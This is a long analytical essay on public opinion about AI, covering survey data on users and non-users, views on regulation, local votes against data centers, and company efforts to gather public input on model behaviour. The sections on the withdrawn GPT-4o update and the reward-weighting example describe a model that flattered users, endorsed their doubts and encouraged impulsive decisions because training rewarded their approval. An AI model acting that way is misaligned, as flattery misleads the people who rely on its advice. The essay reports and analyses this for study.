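Acceptance fell while experience with AI was spreading fast. By the second survey, 45% of respondents had tried ChatGPT, and a third of those used it regularly. But each survey sampled different people, so the results can't show whether those who tried it became less accepting. If outright rejection grew by about 11 points among the 55% who hadn't tried it, that alone would account for the overall 6-point rise.

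Baumann and colleagues suggest that news stories about chatbots' errors and biases made people more sceptical, though they say their study doesn't establish a cause. The share of Swiss news articles mentioning AI roughly tripled over the period. People with university degrees hardly changed their views, while those with less education became more critical.

In each of the seven cases, an institution uses AI to make a decision about a person, so the Swiss results are compatible with people being satisfied with the chatbots they use themselves. But the results are evidence against the hope that this satisfaction will quickly make people comfortable with AI in courts and hospitals.

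### Following the same people

A Dutch panel study tests more directly whether news coverage turned people against ChatGPT. *The next media-fueled moral technology panic* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the same adults four times between January and October 2023, though the number of participants fell from 1,212 to 750. Those who had heard of ChatGPT rated its effect on society from 1 (it will make society worse) to 7 (it will make society better).

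The average ratings were 3.58, 3.32, 3.54 and 3.59, all slightly below the midpoint of 4. Dubèl and colleagues report a slight trend toward more positive views, but their statistical model predicts each answer from the person's previous one, so it has to leave out the first set of answers and start from the spring dip. Over the whole year, the average was almost unchanged.

To measure the influence of the news, the researchers collected 2,056 Dutch articles about ChatGPT and used a language model to classify each sentence that mentioned it as positive, neutral or negative. They then estimated what each participant had read from how often they used each of 17 outlets, how many of the articles each outlet had published in the previous four weeks, and how favourable those articles were.

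People who read more coverage heard of ChatGPT sooner. Among participants who hadn't yet heard of it, the model predicts 54% of those with high exposure would hear of it by the next survey, compared with 45% with low exposure. But the tone of the coverage had no significant effect on whether people expected ChatGPT to make society better or worse.

This result is some evidence against the impersonal impact hypothesis, which holds that news changes people's beliefs about society, but it isn't decisive. The tone of Dutch coverage was fairly steady, so readers had little change to react to, and the researchers knew which newspapers people usually read but not which articles. They also recruited from an online panel of volunteers. Finally, they asked about ChatGPT by name, whereas Pew asked about AI in general. That difference in wording may explain why Dutch opinion held steady in the same months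 that American concern jumped.

Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation* describes a panel designed to show how people's trust in their own chatbot develops. A research institute in Tübingen, Germany, surveyed Americans six times, about two months apart, from late 2024 to mid-2025. Each time, participants rated how useful and how creepy they found their favourite chatbot and how much they trusted it, and said whether they would let AI make decisions for them. In the last survey, they also reported how many tasks they had handed over and whether AI made them anxious or raised ethical concerns.

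Ehrhardt's conference abstract describes tests that compare each person with her own average, but gives no results. For example, if a woman usually rates her chatbot's usefulness at 5 and gives it a 6 in March, the test is whether her trust in May is above its usual level. This comparison removes fixed differences between people, such as a lifelong fondness for gadgets, and so deals with much of the selection problem.

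Dropout will complicate any results, because only 434 of the original 1,007 participants took part in the sixth survey. If people who distrusted their chatbots were more likely to drop out, average trust would appear to rise even if nobody changed their mind. Comparing each person's answers over time avoids that error, but the findings would still mainly describe the people who stayed.

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes a much smaller panel of 114 people. Their self-rated dependence on AI rose over more than a year, while both their positive and their negative attitudes toward it weakened. If that happens widely, people may come to depend on AI as they do on electricity, without strong feelings either way. Most polls would miss this change because a net score could stay the same as both attitudes weakened.

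### A change in users or a change of mind

The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed Americans in February–March and June–July 2026. Of the 1,330 people in the spring survey, 1,241 also took part in the summer. The share of the full sample expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country fell from 41.9% to 39.5%, but the margin of error on that change is almost 5 points. Among people who answered both times, the average change was a 1.4-point drop, with a margin of error of nearly 4 points.

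The surveys could detect a real shift. Over the same four months, opposition to new data centers in respondents' own areas rose from 49% to 61%, far more than chance would produce. Opinion about AI's overall impact apparently moved much less.

Even a small change in the total can conceal larger ones. The total depends on how many people belong to each usage group and on how negative each group is, and these can move in opposite directions. The following calculation separates them:

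change in total = sum of (change in group's share × its average negative rate) + sum of (change in group's negative rate × its average share)

A group's negative rate is the percentage of its members who expect a negative impact, and the averages are taken over the two surveys.

| Group | Share of adults | Negative rate | Effect of change in share | Effect of change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
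| Non-users | 16% → 21% | 46% → 54% | +2.4 | +1.5 |
| Light users | 45% → 45% | 47% → 40% | −0.2 | −3.2 |
| Heavy users | 38% → 34% | 34% → 29% | −1.4 | −1.8 |
| All adults | | 42% → 39% | +0.8 | −3.5 |

(The spring shares add up to 99% because of rounding, so the calculation scales them up slightly. Rounding is also why the two effects add up to −2.7 instead of the published −2.4.)

Reported use of AI fell between the surveys, which is surprising in 2026, with the share who used it almost every day dropping from 22% to 16%. Summer holidays may be part of the reason, since daily use among adults under 30 fell from 25% to 14%, but it also fell among people over 65, few of whom work or study. This decline in use added about 1 point to the negative total. Changes in opinion within the groups subtracted 3 to 4 points, all from the two groups of users.

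Average attitudes toward AI can improve among users and worsen among non-users without anyone changing their mind, because people move between the two groups. Suppose 9 of 20 non-users and 19 of 40 light users are negative about AI. If five of the negative light users then stop using it, the negative share rises from 45% to 56% among non-users and falls from 47.5% to 40% among light users.

| | Non-users who are negative | Light users who are negative | Everyone who is negative |
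|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 9 of 20 (45%) | 19 of 40 (48%) | 28 of 60 |
| After | 14 of 25 (56%) | 14 of 35 (40%) | 28 of 60 |

When people move between usage groups, non-users can look much more hostile to AI and light users much friendlier, by about as much as in Annenberg's surveys, even if nobody changes their mind. Annenberg could rule this out by grouping people by how much they used AI in the spring and keeping them in those groups for the summer. It already has the necessary answers from its 1,241 repeat respondents, but its published tables don't break them down this way.

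Based on the summer figures, if every non-user became a heavy user and adopted the opinions of today's heavy users, the negative share of the public would fall by about 5 points (0.21 × 25), from 39% to 34%. This is optimistic, because some of the difference between the groups surely comes from selection. A larger improvement would require people who already use AI to change their minds too.

The same calculation works for Google's figures. In 2025, 69% of users and 29% of everyone else were mainly excited. Fewer people used AI in 2024, so the same rates would have produced an overall figure of about 48% that year, but the actual figure was 57%. By this estimate, growth in use raised overall excitement by about 6 points, while falling excitement within the two groups lowered it by about 9.

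Here too, some of the fall within each group may come from non-users becoming users. Those who started using AI in 2025 were probably less enthusiastic than earlier users but more enthusiastic than people who still hadn't tried it, so their move would lower the average in both groups. That shift can't explain why enthusiasm also fell overall, though. If trying AI made the newcomers more enthusiastic, something else outweighed that effect.

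### How settled these opinions are

Annenberg also published the correlation between each person's answers in the two surveys, where 1 means the spring answers predicted the summer ones perfectly and 0 means they didn't help at all. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country, 0.66 for how often people used AI, and 0.55 for new data centers. People's forecasts for the whole country were about as stable as their accounts of their own recent behaviour.

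The figure of 0.64 probably overstates slightly how settled the public's opinions are. It covers only 1,089 of the 1,241 people who took both surveys, apparently because Annenberg left out anyone who answered "not sure" in either one, and those people presumably have the least settled opinions.

In a 1964 essay, *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, the political scientist Philip Converse examined how the same Americans had answered political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, people switched sides so haphazardly that Converse concluded many had no real opinion and had picked an answer only because they were asked. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes. Questions about AI's impact on the country over 10 years might produce them too, since many people have never had a reason to work out what they think.

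Suppose that some of Annenberg's respondents hold fixed opinions and the rest choose at random, with the same overall mix of answers in both groups. The correlation would then equal the share with fixed opinions, so 64% would hold fixed opinions and 36% would be guessing.

The political scientist Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague questions can make people with stable opinions look inconsistent. Someone who thinks AI will do slightly more harm than good might choose "somewhat negative" in March and "equally positive and negative" in July. Other respondents may have changed their minds for good reasons, such as a layoff at work or a new model that impressed them.

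A third survey of the same people would help distinguish these possibilities. If the inconsistency comes from guessing or vague wording, answers from the first and third surveys should also correlate at about 0.64, because neither effect grows with time. If people's opinions are steadily changing, the correlation should fall to about 0.41 (0.64 × 0.64).

Guessing can't account for the rise in concern among young adults, because random changes mostly cancel out in a large sample. But it could distort comparisons between firsthand reports and general attitudes. A user who knows that her chatbot saves her time but has no view about AI's effect on the country may guess "negative", and the pollster will then count her among the people who like AI tools but fear AI in general.

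Guessing would also make users and non-users look more alike than they are. If 36% of each had answered at random, with the same mix of answers in both groups, the 25-point gap between non-users and heavy users in the summer survey would be about 39 points among people with real opinions (25 ÷ 0.64).

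## What users and non-users want from government

In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of June and July 2026, heavy AI users were only slightly less supportive of regulation than non-users, although the two groups disagreed widely about what AI will do to the country. If liking AI tools made people want less regulation, the gap in support should have been much larger.

| Answer | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
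|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the country will be negative | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| Government has done about the right amount | 15% | 21% | 29% |
| Government has done too much | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | 64% | 60% | 60% |
| Support new data centers in their area | 11% | 14% | 17% |

The shares of non-users and heavy users who said "too little" differed by 8 points, with a margin of error of about 9 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Heavy users are probably still a little more content with the present rules, because in the spring survey 60% of them said "too little", compared with 70% of light users, and chance would seldom produce a difference that large.

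People can be content with the present rules without wanting fewer of them. Only 6% of heavy users said the government had done too much, about half the share among non-users. "Too little" led "too much" by 57 points among heavy users and 58 among non-users, although the groups' net scores on AI's impact are 45 points apart. At least 34% of heavy users (63 minus 29) must think the government has done too little even though they don't expect AI's impact on the country to be negative.

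Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a progressive polling project, found in October that 40% of frequent users were more hopeful than anxious about AI and 26% were more anxious than hopeful. Among people who used it rarely or never, the figures were 11% and 58%. Yet 62% of frequent users wanted more regulation, as did 57% of people who said they love the technology and 66% of all adults.

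### Why people who like the tools want rules

Kinder and Kiewiet's work on elections suggested that people's views on regulation would follow what they expect AI to do to the country. Annenberg's results fit that only partly. If people decided about regulation mainly from an overall forecast, a 25-point gap in forecasts should have produced more than an 8-point gap in views on regulation.

Worries about specific harms may better explain what people want from government. Heavy users and non-users expected nearly the same harm to privacy and jobs, both of which a government might plausibly regulate. A bookkeeper who is delighted with her chatbot can still want a law on what its maker does with her clients' records.

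People who use AI may also distrust the companies that make it. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) reports a July poll of closely contested congressional districts in which 65% of respondents viewed AI companies unfavourably and 23% favourably. Most American adults use AI, so many of those with an unfavourable view presumably use it too.

Personal stakes seem to matter too. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Their respondents chose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals, which differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. Safety made a proposal 12 percentage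 points more likely to win than innovation did, about four times the effect of either other feature. The preference for safety was stronger among people who expected AI to affect them personally, which sits awkwardly with the idea that people judge such policies by the nation's interests alone. (It doesn't refute the idea, since people who expect AI to change their own lives may also expect it to change the country.)

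In the same study, people who knew more about AI supported regulation more. Heavy use, however, is a poor measure of knowledge about AI. In *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, a summer 2026 survey by Rutgers University researchers, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. But when asked to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49% right and the whole sample 48%.

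Using AI may still affect policy views. In the British experiment, people who had just used ChatGPT were 7 to 10 points less likely to want the government to limit some forms of AI. Annenberg's gap on regulation is about the same size, so use could account for all of it. But even if every non-user adopted heavy users' views, most Americans would still say the government has done too little.

### Party and confidence in AI

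The Rutgers survey questioned 5,154 adults in July and on August 1, 2026. Worry was almost as common among daily users (48%) as in the whole sample (50%). Asked to choose, 59% of all respondents said AI should be strictly regulated because of its risks, and 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation.

In late 2024, Rutgers also asked whether people were confident that AI would act in the public interest.

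| Confident in AI to act in the public interest | Late 2024 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 56% | 44% |
| Republicans | 45% | 56% |
| All adults | 46% | 46% |

Democrats went from an 11-point lead to a 12-point deficit, and the national figure did not move at all.

Experience with AI tools is a poor explanation for the swap. The share of adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% to 72% over the period, but the parties differ little in how often they use AI. In Annenberg's summer survey, 33% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans were heavy users. Experience could therefore explain the swap only if it had made Republicans more confident and Democrats less confident.

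The change of president in January 2025 is a much more likely cause of the 23-point swing. Donald Trump has opposed slowing AI down, and people asked whether AI will "act in the public interest" may think about whoever is in charge of it. Rutgers did not test this explanation. Its respondents were also volunteers, and the researchers weighted them by age, education and several other traits but not by party. Somewhat different kinds of Democrats and Republicans may therefore have signed up each time, though that seems unlikely to explain such a large swing. Party can apparently move a general attitude by more than 10 points in under two years while both sides keep using the same tools.

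Democrats and Republicans don't differ much on AI policy. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation. Annenberg found a far wider gap, with 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans saying the government had done too little. The wording probably explains most of the contrast. Rutgers asked people what they wanted, while Annenberg asked them to judge what the government had done, which in 2026 partly meant judging Trump. Anyone using Annenberg's question to study how AI use affects policy views therefore has to account for a party gap almost three times as large as the gap between heavy users and non-users.

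### Votes on data centers

On 3 November 2026, some Americans voted on AI's infrastructure. CNBC counted 41 local measures on data centers in 10 states, and voters sided against data centers in all but one, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026).

Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*, lists 27 measures that limited or opposed data centers, all of which passed, and 13 that favored them, all of which failed. CNBC was therefore not quite right to describe all 41 as restrictions. The 27 included five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Nine of the 41 measures were non-binding. The one vote that didn't favor limits was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for certain developments, including data centers.

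Poll answers were close to the results of these votes. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that 77% of voters rejected data center development. In Annenberg's summer survey, 61% of adults opposed new data centers in their area and 14% supported them, so opponents made up 81% of those who took a side. The match is partly luck, because the towns were not a random sample. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, in places where opponents had already organised.

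The reasons that voters and campaigners gave were mostly local:

- Jamil Davis, an organiser with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people he canvassed nearly always brought up utility bills and data centers. Davis also objected that companies choose mainly Black communities for their sites.
- Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, lists worries about water, electricity, land and noise from cooling systems and generators.
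- In Texas, where data centers were an issue for candidates, campaigners attacked a sales tax exemption. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, puts its projected cost at nearly $3.3 billion and quotes an organiser who said rural voters connected such giveaways with school closures.

These accounts come from journalists and campaigners, and they don't show how many voters held each motive. Still, the quality of chatbots hardly comes up in them. A resident of Granville, Ohio, could vote for her town's data center ban and ask ChatGPT for a recipe that evening, because the computers that answer her can be anywhere. She gives up the tax revenue and jobs that a data center might have brought. If every town in the country did the same, she might notice a difference in her chatbot, but no ballot offered that choice. Data centers also run social media and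 streaming, so a vote against one isn't specifically a vote against AI.

Opposition to local data centers grew about equally among users and non-users between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys. It rose by 11 points among non-users and by 12 among both light and heavy users, while respondents' forecasts of AI's impact on the country did not get worse.

Some of the opposition may still be about AI. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, describes a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. Given the choice between banning a local data center and having one built under no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. But the option with required safeguards won all six forced choices that included it. Some voters' opposition therefore seems to depend on how the government regulates AI as well as on water and noise.

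### What people would give up for regulation

A sceptic can accept all of these polls and still doubt that they mean much, because respondents can support "more regulation" without naming a rule, paying for it or caring much about it. There is some support for this doubt in Navigator Research's October poll, where only 21% of Americans put AI among the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to work on, while 61% chose inflation and the cost of living. Support for regulation could shrink quickly if it raised prices.

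Agreement on AI rules shrinks when questions are more specific. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a 2025 Gallup survey in which 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules, but only 54% said the US government should write the rules for private companies, and 53% wanted companies to draw up shared rules together.

Several pollsters have tried to address the objection by stating a downside in the question. Gallup asked about rules that would slow AI development. The Harris poll in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) asked about delayed breakthroughs. *AI Governance*, from the AI policy non-profit Fathom, describes a spring 2026 survey that included several downsides, such as a loss of American control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work.

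| Survey | What people might have to accept | Chose rules or caution | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Slower development of AI | 80% | 9% |
| Axios | Later breakthroughs | 77% | 23% |
| Fathom | Less US control over its own path to AGI | 49% | 41% |

Fathom also asked people to rate principles that were worded to include a tradeoff. Verification "even if it slows innovation" was important to 86%, and accountability even if it creates liability for companies was important to 87%. Support was nearly the same for the versions that mentioned no tradeoff.

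That support is less impressive because the rules would require most respondents to give up little. Companies would pay for liability, and most of the public would welcome slower development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans held that view, while 8% thought development was too slow. A question that offers safety rules "even if" AI slows down therefore offers most respondents two things they want. Losing ground to other countries is closer to a real sacrifice, and Fathom's majority nearly disappeared when its question included that trade-off. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that voters still preferred rules when given that trade-off in February 2026. Both surveys lean towards regulation, but Fathom's figures suggest that this preference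 is fragile.

Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment also makes public opinion look less lopsided than Gallup's 80% to 9%. A 12-point difference means proposals that put safety first won about 56% of the time and those that put innovation first won about 44%. Some pairs may have shared an aim, which would shrink the difference, but many people evidently chose a proposal that put innovation first because they liked its other features or preferred that aim.

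Fathom's survey contains the clearest sign that users might differ from everyone else in what they want from government. Its "super-users" were consistently the most willing to trade governance for speed. They were also younger, more often male and slightly more Republican than other respondents, so their use of AI may not be the reason. Fathom's sample was also unusually favorable to AI. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reports that 40% were excited about it and 23% concerned, whereas Pew found 9% mainly excited and 52% mainly concerned in June.

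None of these questions measures how much users themselves would pay. *What is Generative AI Worth?*, a Stanford working paper on a different subject, provides the best available figure. Researchers offered US adults money to give up chatbots for a month. In March 2026 people wanted $124.50 on average, up from $98 in July 2025, but the median was only $11.40, up from $3.40.

A rule that made chatbots a little slower, more expensive or more cautious would presumably hurt a typical user less than losing them altogether, so most users might still support regulation with modest drawbacks. The average payment people would need to give up chatbots is 11 times the median because some would need a very large one, and those people have good reason to resist rules that would hardly bother anyone else. A pollster could identify them by asking whether people would accept safety rules that added $10 a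 month to the price of a chatbot, or that stopped it from answering medical questions. Non-users would lose nothing directly under either rule, so if firsthand benefits affect what people want from government, users and non-users should differ more on these questions than they did on Annenberg's.

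## Using public input in training and deployment decisions

Companies settle many questions about AI that no law covers, such as how a chatbot talks, what it refuses to do and who can use it. They can collect people's views on these questions in three main ways.

| Method | Who answers | What they judge | What they know when they answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of responses | Users who choose to give a rating | One answer from a chatbot | What the answer was, but rarely how things turned out |
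| Polls | Users and non-users | Usually AI in general | Whatever they happened to know already |
| Deliberative exercises | A few hundred users and non-users who agree to take part | Particular rules | Briefing materials, experts' replies and other people's arguments |

A thumbs-up reports a person's firsthand experience of only one answer. The same person might give a thumbs-up to an answer that drew on her past conversations but tell a pollster that she worries about AI and privacy. After a weekend of discussion, she might support letting AI draw on past conversations as long as she can delete her history.

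### How ratings shape a model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT:

1. Developers start with a model that has already learned from a large amount of text.
2. They train it further on examples of ideal responses, written by people or by existing models.
3. They give it prompts and score the responses it writes. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.
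4. They adjust the model so that it becomes more likely to write high-scoring responses and less likely to write low-scoring ones.

Developers repeat the last two steps many times. Users can't rate every response, so developers usually train a second model on past ratings to predict how users would rate new responses.

The result depends on how much weight each signal gets. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan. A candid response scores 0.8 on the other signals and 0.5 on predicted user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If w is the weight on approval, then

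total score = (1 − w) × other signals + w × user approval

With a weight of 0.1 on user feedback, the candid response scores 0.77 and the flattering one 0.63. With a weight of 0.4, the flattering response scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68. The ranking changes when the weight passes one third, so a developer who only wanted to listen to users a bit more could end up with a model that flatters them.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

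Something like this happened after Thursday 24 April 2025, when OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users had at the time. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that this signal and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings therefore probably contributed to the problem, but OpenAI didn't show that they would have caused it alone.

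Before the release, OpenAI had let a small number of users try the new version, and they seemed to like it. Its automated tests also looked good, though none measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' feedback over the testers' concerns, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Immediate approval is a poor guide when the consequences of an answer come later. A bookkeeper who asks whether to quit her job that afternoon and open a bakery may enjoy an enthusiastic yes and rate it highly. She will know whether the advice was good in about a year, but ChatGPT won't ask her to rate it again then. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on "short-term feedback".

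The episode doesn't show that the test users changed their minds, because OpenAI didn't report asking them again. User feedback also helped the company notice the problem after the release. Ratings may therefore be safer as a warning of failures than as a target for training. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered any training on thumbs-up data risky. OpenAI still finds the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it promised to block future releases over bad behaviour even when user feedback looks good.

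### Asking the public to write the rules

Developers can also ask people what rules a model should follow. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, tried this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) gives the invitation: "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!"

For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 US adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on proposed rules and could add their own after 30 votes. They cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and rules that training couldn't implement, which left 275 statements.

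To choose among these, the researchers sorted participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns. They then scored each statement by multiplying the share of each group that agreed with it:

consensus score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Suppose group A has 800 members and group B has 200. If 95% of A and 60% of B support a rule, the rule has 88% support overall but a score of only 0.57. A rule that 86% of each group supports has slightly less support overall but scores 0.74. The cutoff was about 0.72, so only the second rule would qualify.

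A score of 0.72 requires at least 72% agreement in both groups, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) oversimplifies when it describes the process as a kind of majority rule. But the method does little for a minority whose members are spread across the two groups. If 5% of each group objected to a rule because it would harm disabled people, the rule could still score 0.90.

Anthropic's researchers then trained one model with the public's list of rules and another with the company's own, keeping everything else the same. During this kind of training, a model compares responses using principles such as "Choose the response that is most friendly", so the written rules partly replace human ratings. About half the ideas on the two lists overlapped. The public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and on being easy to understand and accessible to people with disabilities.

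The model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. It also answered some questions that the other model refused, such as whether the moon landing was faked. Yet Huang and colleagues found that people who chatted with both models had little preference between them. The models' helpfulness scores did not differ significantly, and the gap in their harmlessness scores implies that people preferred one model in about 53% of comparisons. Developers who relied on such ratings alone could easily have concluded that the choice of rules made no difference.

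For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to each review between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. For each prompt, they ranked four possible responses and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, and most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

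The 80% figure is hard to interpret. If OpenAI counted agreement on pairs of responses, random ranking would score 50%. But 100% would be impossible if participants disagreed with one another. Suppose that 80% of people prefer the first response in every pair and 20% prefer the second. A rulebook that always ranked the first response higher would score 80%, the highest possible score.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals for changing the Model Spec. After an internal review, it adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

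Neither exercise asked people to make difficult trade-offs. Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve conflicts between the public's rules. OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged responses in isolation, for example ranking erotica without having to consider children's safety.

### Deliberative polls on chatbots

A deliberative poll is supposed to fill this gap by showing people arguments on each side before asking for their final opinions. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held one on how chatbots should treat their users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend discussing proposals in small online groups and questioning experts. Another 1,108 people answered the same surveys without joining the discussions.

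The table shows the percentage of participants who held each view before and after the event.

| View | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has a positive impact | 78 → 82 | 56 → 61 | 66 → 75 | 50 → 54 |
| Chatbots reproduce biases in their training data | 48 → 51 | 56 → 60 | 53 → 64 | 57 → 69 |
| Oppose chatbots using past conversations without telling the user | 43 → 57 | 49 → 62 | 36 → 47 | 36 → 52 |
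| Favour chatbots using past conversations if users know and can delete them | 77 → 83 | 78 → 81 | 75 → 88 | 67 → 78 |
| Oppose making chatbots as humanlike as possible without telling the user | 54 → 64 | 71 → 79 | 67 → 71 | 61 → 71 |

Participants became more positive about AI but also more opposed to some of the things a company might do with it. A company that looked only at the first row might conclude that people had become more relaxed about chatbots in general. The other rows would be far more useful to someone designing a chatbot.

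Some people who had no opinion before the discussion also formed one. In the United States, opposition to secretly using past conversations rose by 16 percentage points, while support fell by 10 and the share who didn't know fell by 6. The comparison group makes it unlikely that outside events caused the changes in opinion on this proposal. In Brazil, average support for it fell by 1.1 points more, on a scale from 0 to 10, among participants than among people who hadn't taken part.

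The share of Americans at the event who had ever used ChatGPT or something similar rose from 60% to 71% between the two surveys, so some of the change in their opinions may have come from trying a chatbot for the first time rather than from discussing them.

It is doubtful that the participants were "highly representative" of their countries, as Chang and colleagues claim. YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its volunteer panels, and only 9% of them took part. Weighting corrected for differences in age, gender and education, but not for interest in AI. Pew found that 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT in 2023, less than a third of the share at the event. Pew asked only about ChatGPT, but that can't explain most of such a large difference.

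The surplus of users probably affected the results. Before the discussions, American users were 20 to 30 points more favourable than non-users to proposals such as letting people use chatbots for romantic relationships. If only 18% of participants had been users, initial support for those proposals would have been about 8 to 12 points lower. Discussion generally narrowed these gaps slightly, but in Brazil and Spain the two groups moved further apart on whether chatbots should be allowed to give offensive answers.

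Meta's use of the results is also unclear. Broxmeyer (2024), in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, says Meta published them so that other companies, researchers and governments could benefit too. Meta told Democracy Technologies, a news site, that its commitment to such input was "very real". It also said it was still working out how best to use the input, which leaves it free to ignore any result it dislikes.

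### Talking with a model instead

A chatbot conversation costs far less than a weekend of discussion for 1,500 people. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested whether the two change people's opinions in similar ways. The study randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to talk with one of six AI models. Three-quarters of the participants discussed a policy topic, and the rest discussed travel. The 65 policy proposals came from four earlier deliberative polls, and half of the topics came from Meta's forum on chatbots.

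The conversations lasted about 10 minutes, and 44% of people who discussed policy said afterwards that they had changed their views. Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support in the conversations. The researchers found no such relationship among people who talked about travel, so using a chatbot alone doesn't explain the relationship.

But the conversations didn't bring people closer together. In the deliberative polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans had shrunk by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale. After the conversations with AI, it was 0.03 points wider, which is no real change. Opinions also became slightly more spread out overall, although the difference from the travel group could be due to chance.

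Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but didn't test this. In surveys reported in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, 47% of participants said that talking with chatbots made them feel more certain of their beliefs. That would be consistent with this explanation, although people can also become more certain because they have learned something.

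The experiment offers another reason not to rely on ratings. Participants rated some models much more accurate, compelling and enjoyable than others, with GPT-5 near the bottom on most of these measures. Yet all six models had similar effects on participants' opinions. People's enjoyment of a conversation is evidently a poor predictor of how much it will influence them.

A chatbot might still help people prepare for a discussion, or help a company guess which opinions would change. But it is a poor substitute for the discussion itself, particularly when the subject is how to regulate chatbots, because the company would then be using its own product to inform people about rules for that product.

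### Whose answers should count

The case for giving users more say is that they know how the tools behave. A person who has never used a chatbot may worry about problems that developers have already fixed, or not know about common ones, such as answers that sound confident but are wrong. However, heavy use doesn't guarantee a good understanding of AI. In the Rutgers survey, daily users were barely better than other people at judging whether statements about AI were accurate. Users' experience is good evidence of how useful a chatbot is to them, but much weaker evidence of how it affects other people.

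AI can affect people who don't use it. An employer may use it to reject their job applications, or a relative may follow its bad advice when acting for them. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, describes deliberative democracy as based on the principle that people affected by a policy should have a right to discuss it and to understand the reasons for it. On that principle, a company can't leave people out just because they aren't customers. Asking only users could also miss a collective harm like the one in the job-application example, where everyone would rate the chatbot as helpful even though its spread had left them all worse off.

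Some people have no settled opinion, and political scientists' work on non-attitudes suggests that they may answer anyway. Huang and colleagues found in their pilots that people who had never read about or discussed generative AI gave poor-quality data, so they excluded such people from the main study. This probably made the rules more coherent, but it also left out some of the people least able to influence AI in other ways. For places where few people have encountered generative AI, Huang and colleagues recommend spending more time explaining the technology. That seems the better remedy wherever there is money for it.

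Deliberation comes closest to giving everyone affected an informed say, but only a few people can take part. Even if the 393 Americans at Meta's forum had been a random sample, the margin of error would have been about 5 percentage points. People who agree to spend a weekend discussing chatbots are also likely to care more about them than most people do.

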